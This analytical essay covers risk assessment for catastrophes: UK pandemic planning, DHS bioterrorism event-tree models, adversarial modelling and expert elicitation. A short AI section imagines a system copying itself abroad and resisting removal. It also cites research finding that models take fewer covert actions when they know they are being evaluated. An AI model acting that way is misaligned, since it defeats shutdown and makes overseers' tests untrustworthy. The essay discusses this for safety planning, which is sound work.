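Hancock called the assumption that the government could not reduce these numbers a failure of "doctrine". John Edmunds, an epidemiologist, attributed it to the scenario, which left out most countermeasures. Officials said they left them out because nobody can know in advance how well a measure will work against an unknown virus, which is a fair reason. But without them, planners could not use the assessment to estimate how many deaths a large testing and tracing system might prevent, and so could not judge whether it was worth building. A second version of the scenario that included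 such a system would have given them a rough estimate.

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with Hancock. He thought the country should have given more attention to stopping a pandemic, but that it also needed a practical plan for when everything else failed.

Officials had heard the criticism before. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies, and he raised the subject twice with Cabinet Office officials in 2014. In 2017 a board overseeing the next edition agreed that covering prevention was admirable but didn't want it to reduce the document's "agility". Emma Reed, an official responsible for pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

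Because the government hadn't planned for lockdowns, it hadn't studied the harm they might do. British GDP fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. Two years later, a government board noted that the assessments still didn't include a full analysis of such measures.

In its second report, covered in North Edinburgh News' *COVID verdict*, the Inquiry found that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments did and failed to do. Preparing to contain the disease earlier might therefore have reduced both deaths and economic damage.

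### What officials and engineers said

Katharine Hammond ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments from 2016 to 2020. She told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system was meant to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly when something happened. She also said her unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to work through multiple pandemic scenarios.

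Hammond was right that scenarios multiply quickly, since five routes of transmission, three levels of severity and two speeds of spread would give thirty pandemics to plan for. But planners could group those that need the same response, and adding one scenario in which a coronavirus spread as widely as influenza would have covered much of what happened in 2020. Her argument about adapting also depends on which resources planners have prepared. Laboratories that can quickly expand testing are useful against many diseases, but a stockpile of influenza drugs is little help against a coronavirus.

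Several witnesses and departments described COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The Inquiry disagreed, because recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS had shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, offered the more modest defence that no amount of planning can prevent every surprise.

In January 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of the method. *Building resilience*, the Academy's public account of the lessons, examines how other organisations deal with uncertainty. The operator of Britain's electricity system, for example, used four scenarios for supply and demand up to 2050. The Academy recommended using several scenarios for each risk. It also wanted the government to focus less on likelihood and more on the possible impact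 and how prepared the country was.

The events of early 2020 support that advice. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act partly because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was. The scenario should have let planners avoid that question. In her 2010 review of the response to swine flu, Deirdre Hine had warned of a similar problem, that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

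Likelihood still matters, though. If two dangers would do equal damage and cost the same to prepare for, but one is a hundred times more likely, a government should spend money on the likelier one first. The Academy's advice makes most sense once a danger is plausible enough to take seriously. After that, finding out what the country lacks is usually more useful than arguing about whether the chance is 3% or 6%.

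### What the government changed

The Inquiry recommended that risk assessments move away from single worst cases and cover a wider range of scenarios, ways of preventing or reducing an emergency, and the effects of several emergencies at once. It also recommended that they consider long-term risks, vulnerable people and the country's actual capabilities.

In its January 2025 response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planners shouldn't rely on a single scenario. It said that departments already had to consider several and promised to make the variations more prominent. But it defended the reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for building general capabilities. It also kept the system of lead departments, which the Inquiry wanted to abolish for emergencies affecting the whole country. It said that by 2026 it would pilot the Academy's alternative approach, which considers preparedness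 instead of likelihood.

Some of the changes are substantial. The UK Health Security Agency now publishes its own assessment, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition*, with a worst case for each health risk it covers. The medical magazine Pulse reports that influenza and a novel coronavirus have separate worst cases. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office acknowledged that the old pandemic scenario had been based on influenza and said its approach now included five routes of transmission. The government has also held its largest ever pandemic exercise.

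The numbers in the main public scenario have changed much less:

| | Influenza strategy, 2011 | Register, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Influenza | Any respiratory disease |
| Share of population ill | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the ill needing hospital care | 1% to 4% | 4% |
| Share of the ill who die | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Countermeasures | No effective treatment | Unmitigated |

The Cabinet Office gave the two percentages for hospital care and deaths in the 2023 register. The UK Government's new pandemic strategy quotes the 2025 edition as projecting 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths. Officials removed influenza from the scenario's name but kept the 2011 percentages, which produce these totals for a population of 67 million.

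Keeping the numbers may be reasonable, since a severe scenario is still useful for planning hospital capacity. The 2026 guide also warns that the share of people falling ill could be higher or lower than 50%. But a planner who used only this scenario would be preparing for an epidemic that nobody tries to stop, and would need the more detailed assessments to see the effect of countermeasures.

### A worst case for AI

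The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, which it defines as a continuous problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. An acute risk, by contrast, is a sudden event such as a flood or an attack. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He said the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

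The government added seven risks to the register that July, as Defence Online (2026) reported. They include a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a failure of digital systems and interference in democracy, but not loss of control over AI. The guide mentions that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier. Departments also have to show how chronic risks, including AI, could worsen sudden emergencies.

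This works fairly well for the misuse that SaferAI modelled, in which criminals use AI to carry out familiar kinds of attack. It works less well for an emergency that an AI system causes without a human attacker. Such an emergency could happen suddenly, so a definition based on gradual weakening doesn't fit it.

AI catastrophe might have been probable enough to make the list under the old rules. The 2022 forecasting tournament's median estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, come to about 0.2% over five years among AI experts and 0.02% among experienced forecasters. Both are well above the 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) cutoff that officials used in 2014 and 2016. The even spread is a crude assumption, though, and anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the forecasts themselves.

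Extinction, however, would be a useless scenario for emergency planners because nobody would be left to respond. A more useful scenario might involve an AI system that copies itself to computers in several countries and interferes with attempts to remove it. Planners could then ask who has the authority to shut down a data centre and how hospitals would work without the services it hosts.

If the government chose only one scenario for AI, it would probably choose a large cyber attack, because there are data on those. Loss of control might then appear only as a small incident that engineers quickly contain, much as the government used SARS to represent every new disease other than influenza. Preparing for a cyber attack would help with some of the damage from loss of control. But restoring computers from backups works only if the attacker doesn't immediately break into them again, and an AI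 system that was still running probably would.

Leaving out prevention could also be a worse mistake for AI than it was for pandemics. Doctors can treat patients after a disease has spread, but in the catastrophe Carlsmith described, people permanently lose the power to respond. A scenario for that danger would have to concentrate on earlier precautions, such as testing a system before release and keeping the ability to switch it off.

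Another part of the government, the Government Office for Science, already uses several scenarios for AI. In June 2026 its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated a set that the office had first developed in 2023 to help policymakers plan. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from a "slow burn" to a take-off, and officials hope that all departments will use them as a shared starting point. They are meant for testing long-term policy, but emergency planners could use the fastest one to work out what they would need if it happened.

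## Bioterrorism event trees and adversaries who choose

The British risk assessors recognise that attackers can change their plans, which is a problem for any model that assigns a fixed probability to a person's decision. Guarding one target may lead terrorists to choose another, whereas replacing one valve doesn't make the next valve more likely to fail. Barrett and colleagues avoided this problem in their nuclear fault tree by assuming that terrorists strike at random moments.

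A 2004 presidential directive called for a new bioterrorism risk assessment every two years to guide biodefence spending. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006, using an event tree. Risk analysts argued about this approach for about the next five years, and much of the argument was about whether a terrorist's choice belongs in an event tree.

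### Seventeen steps for 28 agents

Battelle, a research organisation in Ohio, built the model for DHS using methods from nuclear reactor safety. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a later review, explains how it worked. The event tree follows an attack through 17 stages. Twelve are decisions by the terrorists, including how often to attack, what kind of target to choose and which of 28 biological agents to use. The other five are chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. Every branch has a probability, including those that represent the terrorists' decisions.

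The full tree was too big to solve whole, so the analysts solved it once for each agent, assuming terrorists were certain to use it. The smallest of the 28 trees had 1,184 scenarios and the largest had 192,928.

Experts had given an uncertain probability for each branch. The analysts combined these probabilities with separate estimates of how many people would die, using 500 Monte Carlo runs for each agent. They weighted each agent's results by the experts' probability that terrorists would choose it, then divided the weighted results by their total so that the 28 average risks added up to 1. The main product was a ranking of the agents by their share of the risk.

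The weighting can change the ranking. Suppose one agent would kill 1,000 people on average if terrorists used it, and the experts see a 10% chance that terrorists would choose it. Another would kill 200 on average, and the experts see a 60% chance that terrorists would choose it. The scores are 100 and 120, so the less deadly agent ranks higher. If the experts had said 45% instead of 60%, it would have ranked lower. According to the National Academies reviewers, the experts in 2006 put about 80% of the probability on three agents. The reviewers wanted DHS to print these probabilities beside the ranking so readers could see how much an agent's rank depended on them.

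### The 2008 review

DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) found the work mostly consistent with accepted practice in reactor and chemical safety, but warned that event trees had not been designed to model intelligent adversaries. The final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was much harsher. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the review committee wrote that DHS should not base future assessments on the model.

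The committee's main objection was that DHS had asked experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice and used their answers as inputs to the model. The committee thought the analysis should produce these probabilities instead. If scientists discovered that an agent was ten times deadlier than they had believed, the 2006 model's expected deaths from that agent would rise tenfold, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would not change. That probability would also stay the same if the government stockpiled a treatment.

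Parnell and colleagues illustrate the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is less convincing than their main point, because an event tree also adds up the risk from all its scenarios. Dividing an attack into 100,000 detailed versions makes each version very unlikely but doesn't change the total probability of an attack. The danger is that someone treats the small number for one scenario as a reason not to guard against it.

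The clearest mathematical error concerned repeated attacks. After one successful attack, suppose that each further attempt succeeds with probability λ, and that the series ends when the authorities stop one. The expected number of successful attacks is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The formula in the DHS report, 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², gives 1.25. When the committee pointed this out, Battelle supplied a new formula that gives 91.

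The committee also thought the model had far more detail than the data could support. Parnell and colleagues say that the equations for the spread of disease needed inputs that nobody had measured for any agent on the list. The committee also considered the 500 runs unnecessary. If the chance of taking a branch is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the overall chance is 20%, and the analysts could have used that. This shortcut works only if the uncertainties at different steps are independent, so it fails in cases like the two warning checks that shared one unknown failure rate.

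Finally, the assessment gave officials little help in deciding what to do. Another chapter of the National Academies review, *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, lists five parts of risk analysis: formulating the problem, assessing the risk, understanding how people perceive it, communicating it and managing it. DHS had done only the first two. An official who wanted to know how a new investment would change the results had to ask an analyst to alter the assumptions and then wait for the answer.

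Dividing each agent's expected deaths by the total made this worse. The committee imagines a set of measures, including cheap detectors the size of a smoke alarm, that cuts the expected deaths from every agent to a third. None of the published numbers would change, because each agent's share of the total would stay the same. An official could use the ranking to choose which agent to study first, but not to tell whether the country had become safer or whether a programme was worth its cost.

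### The department's reply

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the report with a long technical review. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors, in the formula for repeated attacks, and said that this did not affect the ranking because dividing by the total cancelled the error in the number of attacks. This defence relies on the division that the committee had criticised, and it works only if the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same amount. In the committee's table of the 17 stages, how often a group attacks affects both the chance of repeated attacks and the group's choice of target, and therefore of agent, so the error might not cancel exactly.

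DHS had a better answer on the 500 runs. It said that without ranges, leaders would have taken the list as a firm ranking from 1 to 28, when many of the differences were too uncertain to support one. DHS also said that the committee had examined the wrong disease model. It believed that the committee had relied on an outside epidemiologist who heard only part of a February 2007 briefing that covered plans for the next edition. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six agents, with inputs from more than 2,800 articles.

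DHS said that its experts had already taken into account that terrorists choose intelligently. Analysts who follow terrorist groups had discussed the groups' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. The numbers therefore weren't arbitrary, but this doesn't solve the problem of new defences, because each estimate applies only to the defences the analyst had in mind.

DHS also objected to the committee's alternatives because they assumed that terrorists would know which choices would cause the most deaths, although even the US government couldn't always predict this with its own models. DHS called this assumption worst-case planning. A realistic version would need to represent what terrorists believe about the consequences of their choices, and there is even less information about their beliefs than about their actions.

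The attachments to the reply in DHS (2008) include a poll of seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for studying terrorism. The other two had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to supplement it with other methods. The poll is evidence that specialists disagreed with the committee's broadest claims. It provides little evidence about the 2006 assessment itself, which some of the seven may not have known. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who conducted the poll, were also defending PRA in a paper for DHS.

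DHS said the 2008 edition corrected the formula and added environmental damage, agricultural damage and indirect economic losses. It still gave each agent's relative risk, using a revised calculation that a committee member had helped develop. DHS planned to start work in the 2009 financial year on models of terrorists' decisions. Parnell and colleagues had heard about the plans but finished their review before the new edition appeared. They wrote that none of the changes affected their conclusions.

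### Letting the attacker respond

The committee proposed three ways to model an intelligent adversary. One keeps the tree but separates decisions from chance events, so that at each of their decision points the terrorists take the branch that best serves their aims. Another is a game in which the consequences vary at random. The third, a defender-attacker-defender model, has three moves. The government chooses its defences, the attackers see them and choose an attack, and the government then responds with whatever it has prepared. If d is the first set of defences, a the attack and r the response, the government is looking for

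min over d, max over a, min over r of loss(d, a, r)

The analyst solves this from right to left, finding first the best response to each attack, then the attack that does the most damage despite that response, and finally the defences that minimise this damage. The analyst doesn't need to estimate how likely each attack is. The committee acknowledged that the result would be a cautious estimate, since it assumes that attackers choose well.

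A small example with only the first two moves shows how much the method can matter. A group is certain to attack one of two targets, and the government can spend its whole budget on target A or split it between the two. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| | No defence | Everything at A | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the group attacks A | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Loss if the group attacks B | 90 | 90 | 50 |
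| Expected loss with fixed probabilities (80% A, 20% B) | 98 | 26 | 50 |
| Loss if the group picks the worse target | 100 | 90 | 50 |

With fixed probabilities, defending A appears to be the best plan, removing 73% of the risk. But a group that sees the new defences can attack B instead, in which case the loss falls by only 10%. Dividing the budget would have halved the loss. The two methods therefore lead to different recommendations for the government, as well as different estimates of the risk.

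DHS's complaint about all-knowing terrorists is relevant here, because real groups may not notice the defences or may want to attack A for its symbolic value. Suppose that a share s of those who would have attacked A switch to B once the government defends A. The expected loss is then

0.8 × [10(1 − s) + 90s] + 0.2 × 90 = 26 + 64s

which reaches 50, the loss from dividing the budget, when s is 37.5%. So the government doesn't have to believe in a perfect attacker to prefer dividing its budget. It only has to think that more than about three in eight would switch. That is still a judgment about terrorists, but it is an easier one than estimating s exactly, and it makes clear what the decision depends on.

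The third move matters when the government can hold resources in reserve, such as medical supplies that can go to either target after an attack. These supplies reduce the loss wherever the attack happens, so attackers can't avoid them by switching targets. Models with fixed attack probabilities tend to understate the value of such supplies, because a defence tied to the likelier target looks nearly as good.

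### Ezell and colleagues against Brown and Cox

The dispute continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*, where Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of PRA in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox attacked it the following year. Neither side was a neutral observer, since Steven Bennett had managed the 2006 assessment at DHS and Brown had served on the committee.

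Ezell and colleagues favoured a formula that was already common in studies of terrorism:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × consequences if it does

They called the expected loss a useful first indicator of risk, and said that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorism as much as for natural hazards or engineered systems. In the paper attached to DHS's reply, Ezell and von Winterfeldt had already answered the objection about new defences. They argued that analysts should first estimate the chances of different attacks given the present defences, then estimate those chances again when the government considers a new defence.

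This would work in the example above. An analyst who asked again after the government had defended A, and who knew how the group would react, would get the same answer as the attacker-defender model. But the analyst would have to repeat the exercise for every plan the government might consider. Ten targets that can each be defended or left alone give 1,024 plans. A model of how attackers choose can produce the probabilities for all of them.

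Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that even careful updating can fail, because attackers may react to the estimate or know things that the analyst doesn't. In their first example, a group has seen the government's ranking of five possible attacks. It avoids the top two, which the government has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which are probably too difficult, and carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts rank highest will therefore never happen, whatever order they choose. If the group instead copies the attack at the top of the list, any ranking will turn out to be correct, even a random one.

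Keeping the ranking secret would prevent this problem, but not their next one. In it, attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The government can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. If the attackers know only these odds, they will choose B, so the government should defend against B.

If the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work, they use it when it will, which has a 60% chance. Otherwise they fall back on A, which then works 30% of the time. Defending against B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while defending against both saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000. The government's odds were correct, but it chose the wrong defence because it didn't allow for what the attackers might learn.

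In this example, attackers who can research both options attack least often, because they stay at home when they find that neither will work. They attack 72% of the time, and every attack succeeds. Attackers who can't do any research always attack but succeed only 60% of the time, so expected deaths are higher when attackers can research both options. Brown and Cox therefore go too far when they say that the defender faces the lowest risk in that case.

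Timing creates a similar problem for the formula. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on nine days in ten and a 90% chance on the other. The average is 18%, and an expert might reasonably give that figure. But a patient group will wait for the good day and succeed 90% of the time.

In another of their examples, the government has accurate records of more than 2,000 past attacks and still draws the wrong conclusion:

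| Success rate | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B, but a government that has only the last row will think it is four times as vulnerable to A as to B. A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. Strengthening the defences against A could push attackers towards B, and if they all switched, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The example is somewhat contrived, since the elite attackers' rate for B comes from only eleven attacks, but it shows that a government can't predict the effect of a defence from past success rates alone.

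Ezell and Andrew Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

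Brown and Cox's examples disprove the claim that terrorism poses no special problem for these probabilities, but they don't show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice. Ezell and Collins also had a point about scale. Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of attack probabilities that fits what the government knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the two-target example, if s could be anything from 0 to 100%, the worst-case expected loss is 90 for defending A and 50 for dividing the budget, so the government should divide it. The less the government knows about its attackers, the more possibilities it has to prepare for, and the less useful this advice becomes.

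Ezell and von Winterfeldt had accepted in 2008 that analysts need several methods, including game theory. The remaining disagreement was largely about what to do first. An event tree is a reasonable way to organise what analysts know about an attack and to estimate the probability of steps that nobody chooses, such as whether equipment works. Its estimates of how much a visible defence will help are poor unless someone separately works out how the attackers will respond.

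### People and AI systems that adapt

Models of AI misuse face the same difficulty when they estimate the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose 70% of the criminals who use AI for fraud use one company's system, and a new safeguard stops 90% of them. If those criminals give up and the rest carry on as before, AI-assisted fraud falls by 63%. If two thirds of those who are stopped move to another company's unprotected system, fraud falls by only 21%. SaferAI's cyber models estimate the uplift from AI with defences held fixed, so an analyst using them to compare safeguards would have to add this kind of switching.

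Modellers of AI misuse at least have more evidence of how adversaries respond to defences than bioterrorism analysts had in 2006. Bioterrorism is so rare that analysts have hardly any cases of terrorists responding to a new defence, but people try to misuse AI systems often enough for a company to observe how quickly they find a way around a safeguard. The company may not see how many leave for a competitor, and the calculation above depends on that number.

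AI systems may adapt as well. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that AI models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. A failure rate measured in tests could therefore understate the rate in ordinary use, however often the developer repeats the tests. As with attackers who know more than the analyst, the system's behaviour depends on information that the estimate leaves out.

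A developer could follow the committee's approach and ask how much harm a system could do if it behaved well in every test it recognised and badly everywhere else. The developer wouldn't need to estimate how likely this behaviour is. But DHS's objection applies here too, since assuming a perfectly capable adversary could make almost any powerful system look too dangerous to release. For a more realistic answer, the developer would need to find out how reliably the system can tell a test from ordinary use, and what it could do before someone noticed and shut it down.

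## Expert judgment as a source of probabilities

Many inputs to the nuclear, bioterrorism and AI models are specialists' judgments. Specialists will usually give a probability when asked, even if they know nothing that would justify it. The usefulness of their answer depends partly on how the question was worded and partly on how accurate they have been on similar questions.

### The Lugar survey

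Barrett and colleagues based their rate of nuclear terrorism on the most common answer in Lugar (2005), *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, which was a 5% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The average answer was 29%, and the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005) gives the median as 20%. Converted to constant yearly rates, the most common answer is about 0.5%, the median about 2.2% and the average about 3.4%. Using the average of the same answers would have made the terrorism branch of their fault tree nearly seven times as large.

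The experts' answers for the two periods are consistent. The median for five years was 10%, which implies 19% over ten years at a constant rate. This consistency doesn't show that the experts knew the rate.

The answer scale probably pushed the replies upwards. Fox News' *Study 50 Percent Chance of WMD Attack* reported that Lugar's staff asked for a percentage. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the smallest answer above zero. An expert who thinks the chance is one in a thousand has to write a decimal or round it, and rounding up to 1% multiplies the estimate by ten. Errors near the bottom of the scale also can't cancel out, because someone who believes 1% can overshoot by 99 points but undershoot by only one. If 69 of the 79 respondents had answered 1% and the other ten had written 50% to mean "I don't know", the average would have been 7%, even though no one believed that.

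When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction, their answers differed greatly with the format. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, but below one in ten million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" beside examples of rare events. The examples may have lowered the second group's answers, so neither figure shows what people believed, and many probably had no fixed belief to report.

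Combining the answers makes any bias worse. The survey also covered biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and the Fox News headline gave the chance of some kind of attack. If the true chance of each of four independent attacks were 2%, the chance of at least one would be 8%. If the survey format raised each answer to 15%, the combined figure would be 48%.

Later writers also changed what the number meant. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) collected papers that cite the survey, and one of them gives 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the survey question was about an attack anywhere in the world.

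In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) pointed out that 2010 would have to be a very bad year for the five-year estimates to prove accurate. No nuclear attack had occurred by 2015 either. This counts against the survey only slightly, since a 29% chance of an attack leaves a 71% chance of none.

### Two disputes over laboratory escapes

In two well-known cases, estimates of laboratory risk agreed no better than estimates of nuclear terrorism, even though people have caught dangerous diseases in laboratories many times.

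In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam announced that it had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance that such work would start a pandemic:

yearly chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

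For the first factor, they used records from high-containment American laboratories, which had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second, they took a range of 5% to 60% from models of how a new influenza virus would spread from one infected person. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with an estimate of less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, one in 10,000 years, is about three million times higher.

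The two sides agreed that for an outbreak to start, someone has to catch the virus and then pass it on, but they disagreed about which laboratories were comparable. None of the American infections involved a virus, and Fouchier argued that the general rate didn't describe his own facility, where staff handled infected animals in sealed units and had been vaccinated. He also thought that antiviral drugs and quarantine would stop an infected worker from starting an outbreak. These points are all reasonable and lower the estimate.

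It is hard to know how much to lower the estimated risk to account for safeguards. If six safeguards work independently and each cuts the risk tenfold, together they cut it a millionfold. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take the drugs or go into quarantine, so one mistake defeats two safeguards. Treating them as independent is the same error as multiplying the failure rates of two warning checks that both do worse in a crisis. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning is wrong and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right. The risk is then at least one pandemic in ten million years, which is still small but 3,300 times his estimate.

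The other dispute concerned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, where the Department of Homeland Security planned to study foot-and-mouth disease. The virus rarely harms people, but an outbreak among American cattle would be expensive. Reviewers from the National Research Council calculated that the department's 2010 risk assessment implied a nearly 70% chance over fifty years that the virus would escape and cause infection outside the facility, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

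The department improved the design and in 2012 published a new assessment, which put the chance at 0.11% over the same period. As yearly rates, the two figures are 2.4% and 0.002%, which differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The council's reviewers didn't accept the new number either. They said the assessment used overly optimistic and unsupported rates of human error, underestimated how much virus would be available to escape, and mishandled the dependence between failures.

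Better engineering explains some of the drop, but it is hard to say how much. A thousandfold difference can also arise if one team's figure is a tenth of the other's at just three steps in the model. For a step such as "a worker fails to follow the procedure and no one notices", one in a hundred and one in a thousand can both sound sensible.

### How structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a more careful way of asking such questions. Murray and colleagues use a version called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

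The organisers first define each quantity precisely enough that all the experts answer the same question. They often give the experts practice questions, so that they can see how often the true value falls outside ranges they felt sure of. Each expert then makes a private estimate, usually a low, a high and a most likely value. If the panel talked first, the most senior or most confident person could influence the others' initial estimates.

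The experts then see one another's answers, normally without names, and discuss why the answers differ, without aiming to agree. Someone may know of a case the others have missed, or two people may discover that one was imagining a skilled attacker and the other an amateur. Afterwards the experts revise their estimates in private, and the organisers combine them.

The method used to combine experts' estimates can affect the result more than the experts' discussion does. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says one in 100 million. The ordinary average is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.001%, 500 times lower. Neither method is correct in general. The ordinary average barely reflects how low the second estimate is, but a single very low estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean.

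The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of weighting experts by their accuracy. He adds questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't, and asks for ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine answers in ten. Such an expert would capture five or fewer out of ten only about 0.2% of the time, so the method gives little or no weight to an expert who captures only five. Among well-calibrated experts, it gives more weight to those with narrower ranges, because anyone can capture the truth with a wide enough range.

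The weights can change the answer considerably. If an accurate expert says 1% and an inaccurate one says 20%, equal weights give 10.5%, but weights of 90% and 10% give 2.9%. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies and found that, in most of them, performance weights predicted the answers to further test questions better than equal weights did. Cooke was assessing his own method, but the test was fair.

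Testing experts to see how far to trust their judgment works only if the test questions call on the same knowledge as the real ones. A volcanologist's record on past eruptions probably gives some indication of how well they will judge the next one, but there have been no nuclear wars between superpowers on which to test a nuclear strategist.

### What is known about accuracy

The largest test of forecasts about catastrophe is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier geopolitical questions, and 80 experts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates for the period to 2100:

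| Event | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* notes that XPT participants disagreed less about nuclear risk than about AI. The superforecasters expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than the experts did, but thought nuclear conflict was less likely.

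The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and by 2025 the institute could score some of them. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems solved enough problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, to reach the gold medal standard. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. One miss proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but participants also underestimated progress on several benchmarks.

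Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship to their estimates of extinction. Optimists and pessimists about the long run had done about equally well, so the scores gave no reason to trust either group more.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if spread evenly over 21 years. Barrett's fault tree gave a median of 0.9% a year for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia alone, almost four times the experts' figure for all nuclear wars that kill at least ten million people. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

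Forecasters can also estimate how the risk would change under different conditions. Hu, Kamel and Story (2026), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, report a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030, rising to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falling to 1.1% if it doesn't. Together, these numbers imply about a 9% chance of deployment, which critics can also question. Hu and colleagues describe deployment as the most important factor that amplifies the risk. The forecasts alone can't establish this, because the United States would be more likely to deploy weapons when relations were already getting worse, and the worsening relations could account for some of the rise from 1.1% to 3.4%.

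### Twenty orders of magnitude

The most detailed evidence of disagreement comes from three workshops the Carnegie Endowment held in 2024 on possible American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on the countries involved. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths.

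Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate through five further steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region or elsewhere outside its own territory, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also give a probability for skipping steps. They discussed each step but did not share their estimates with each other.

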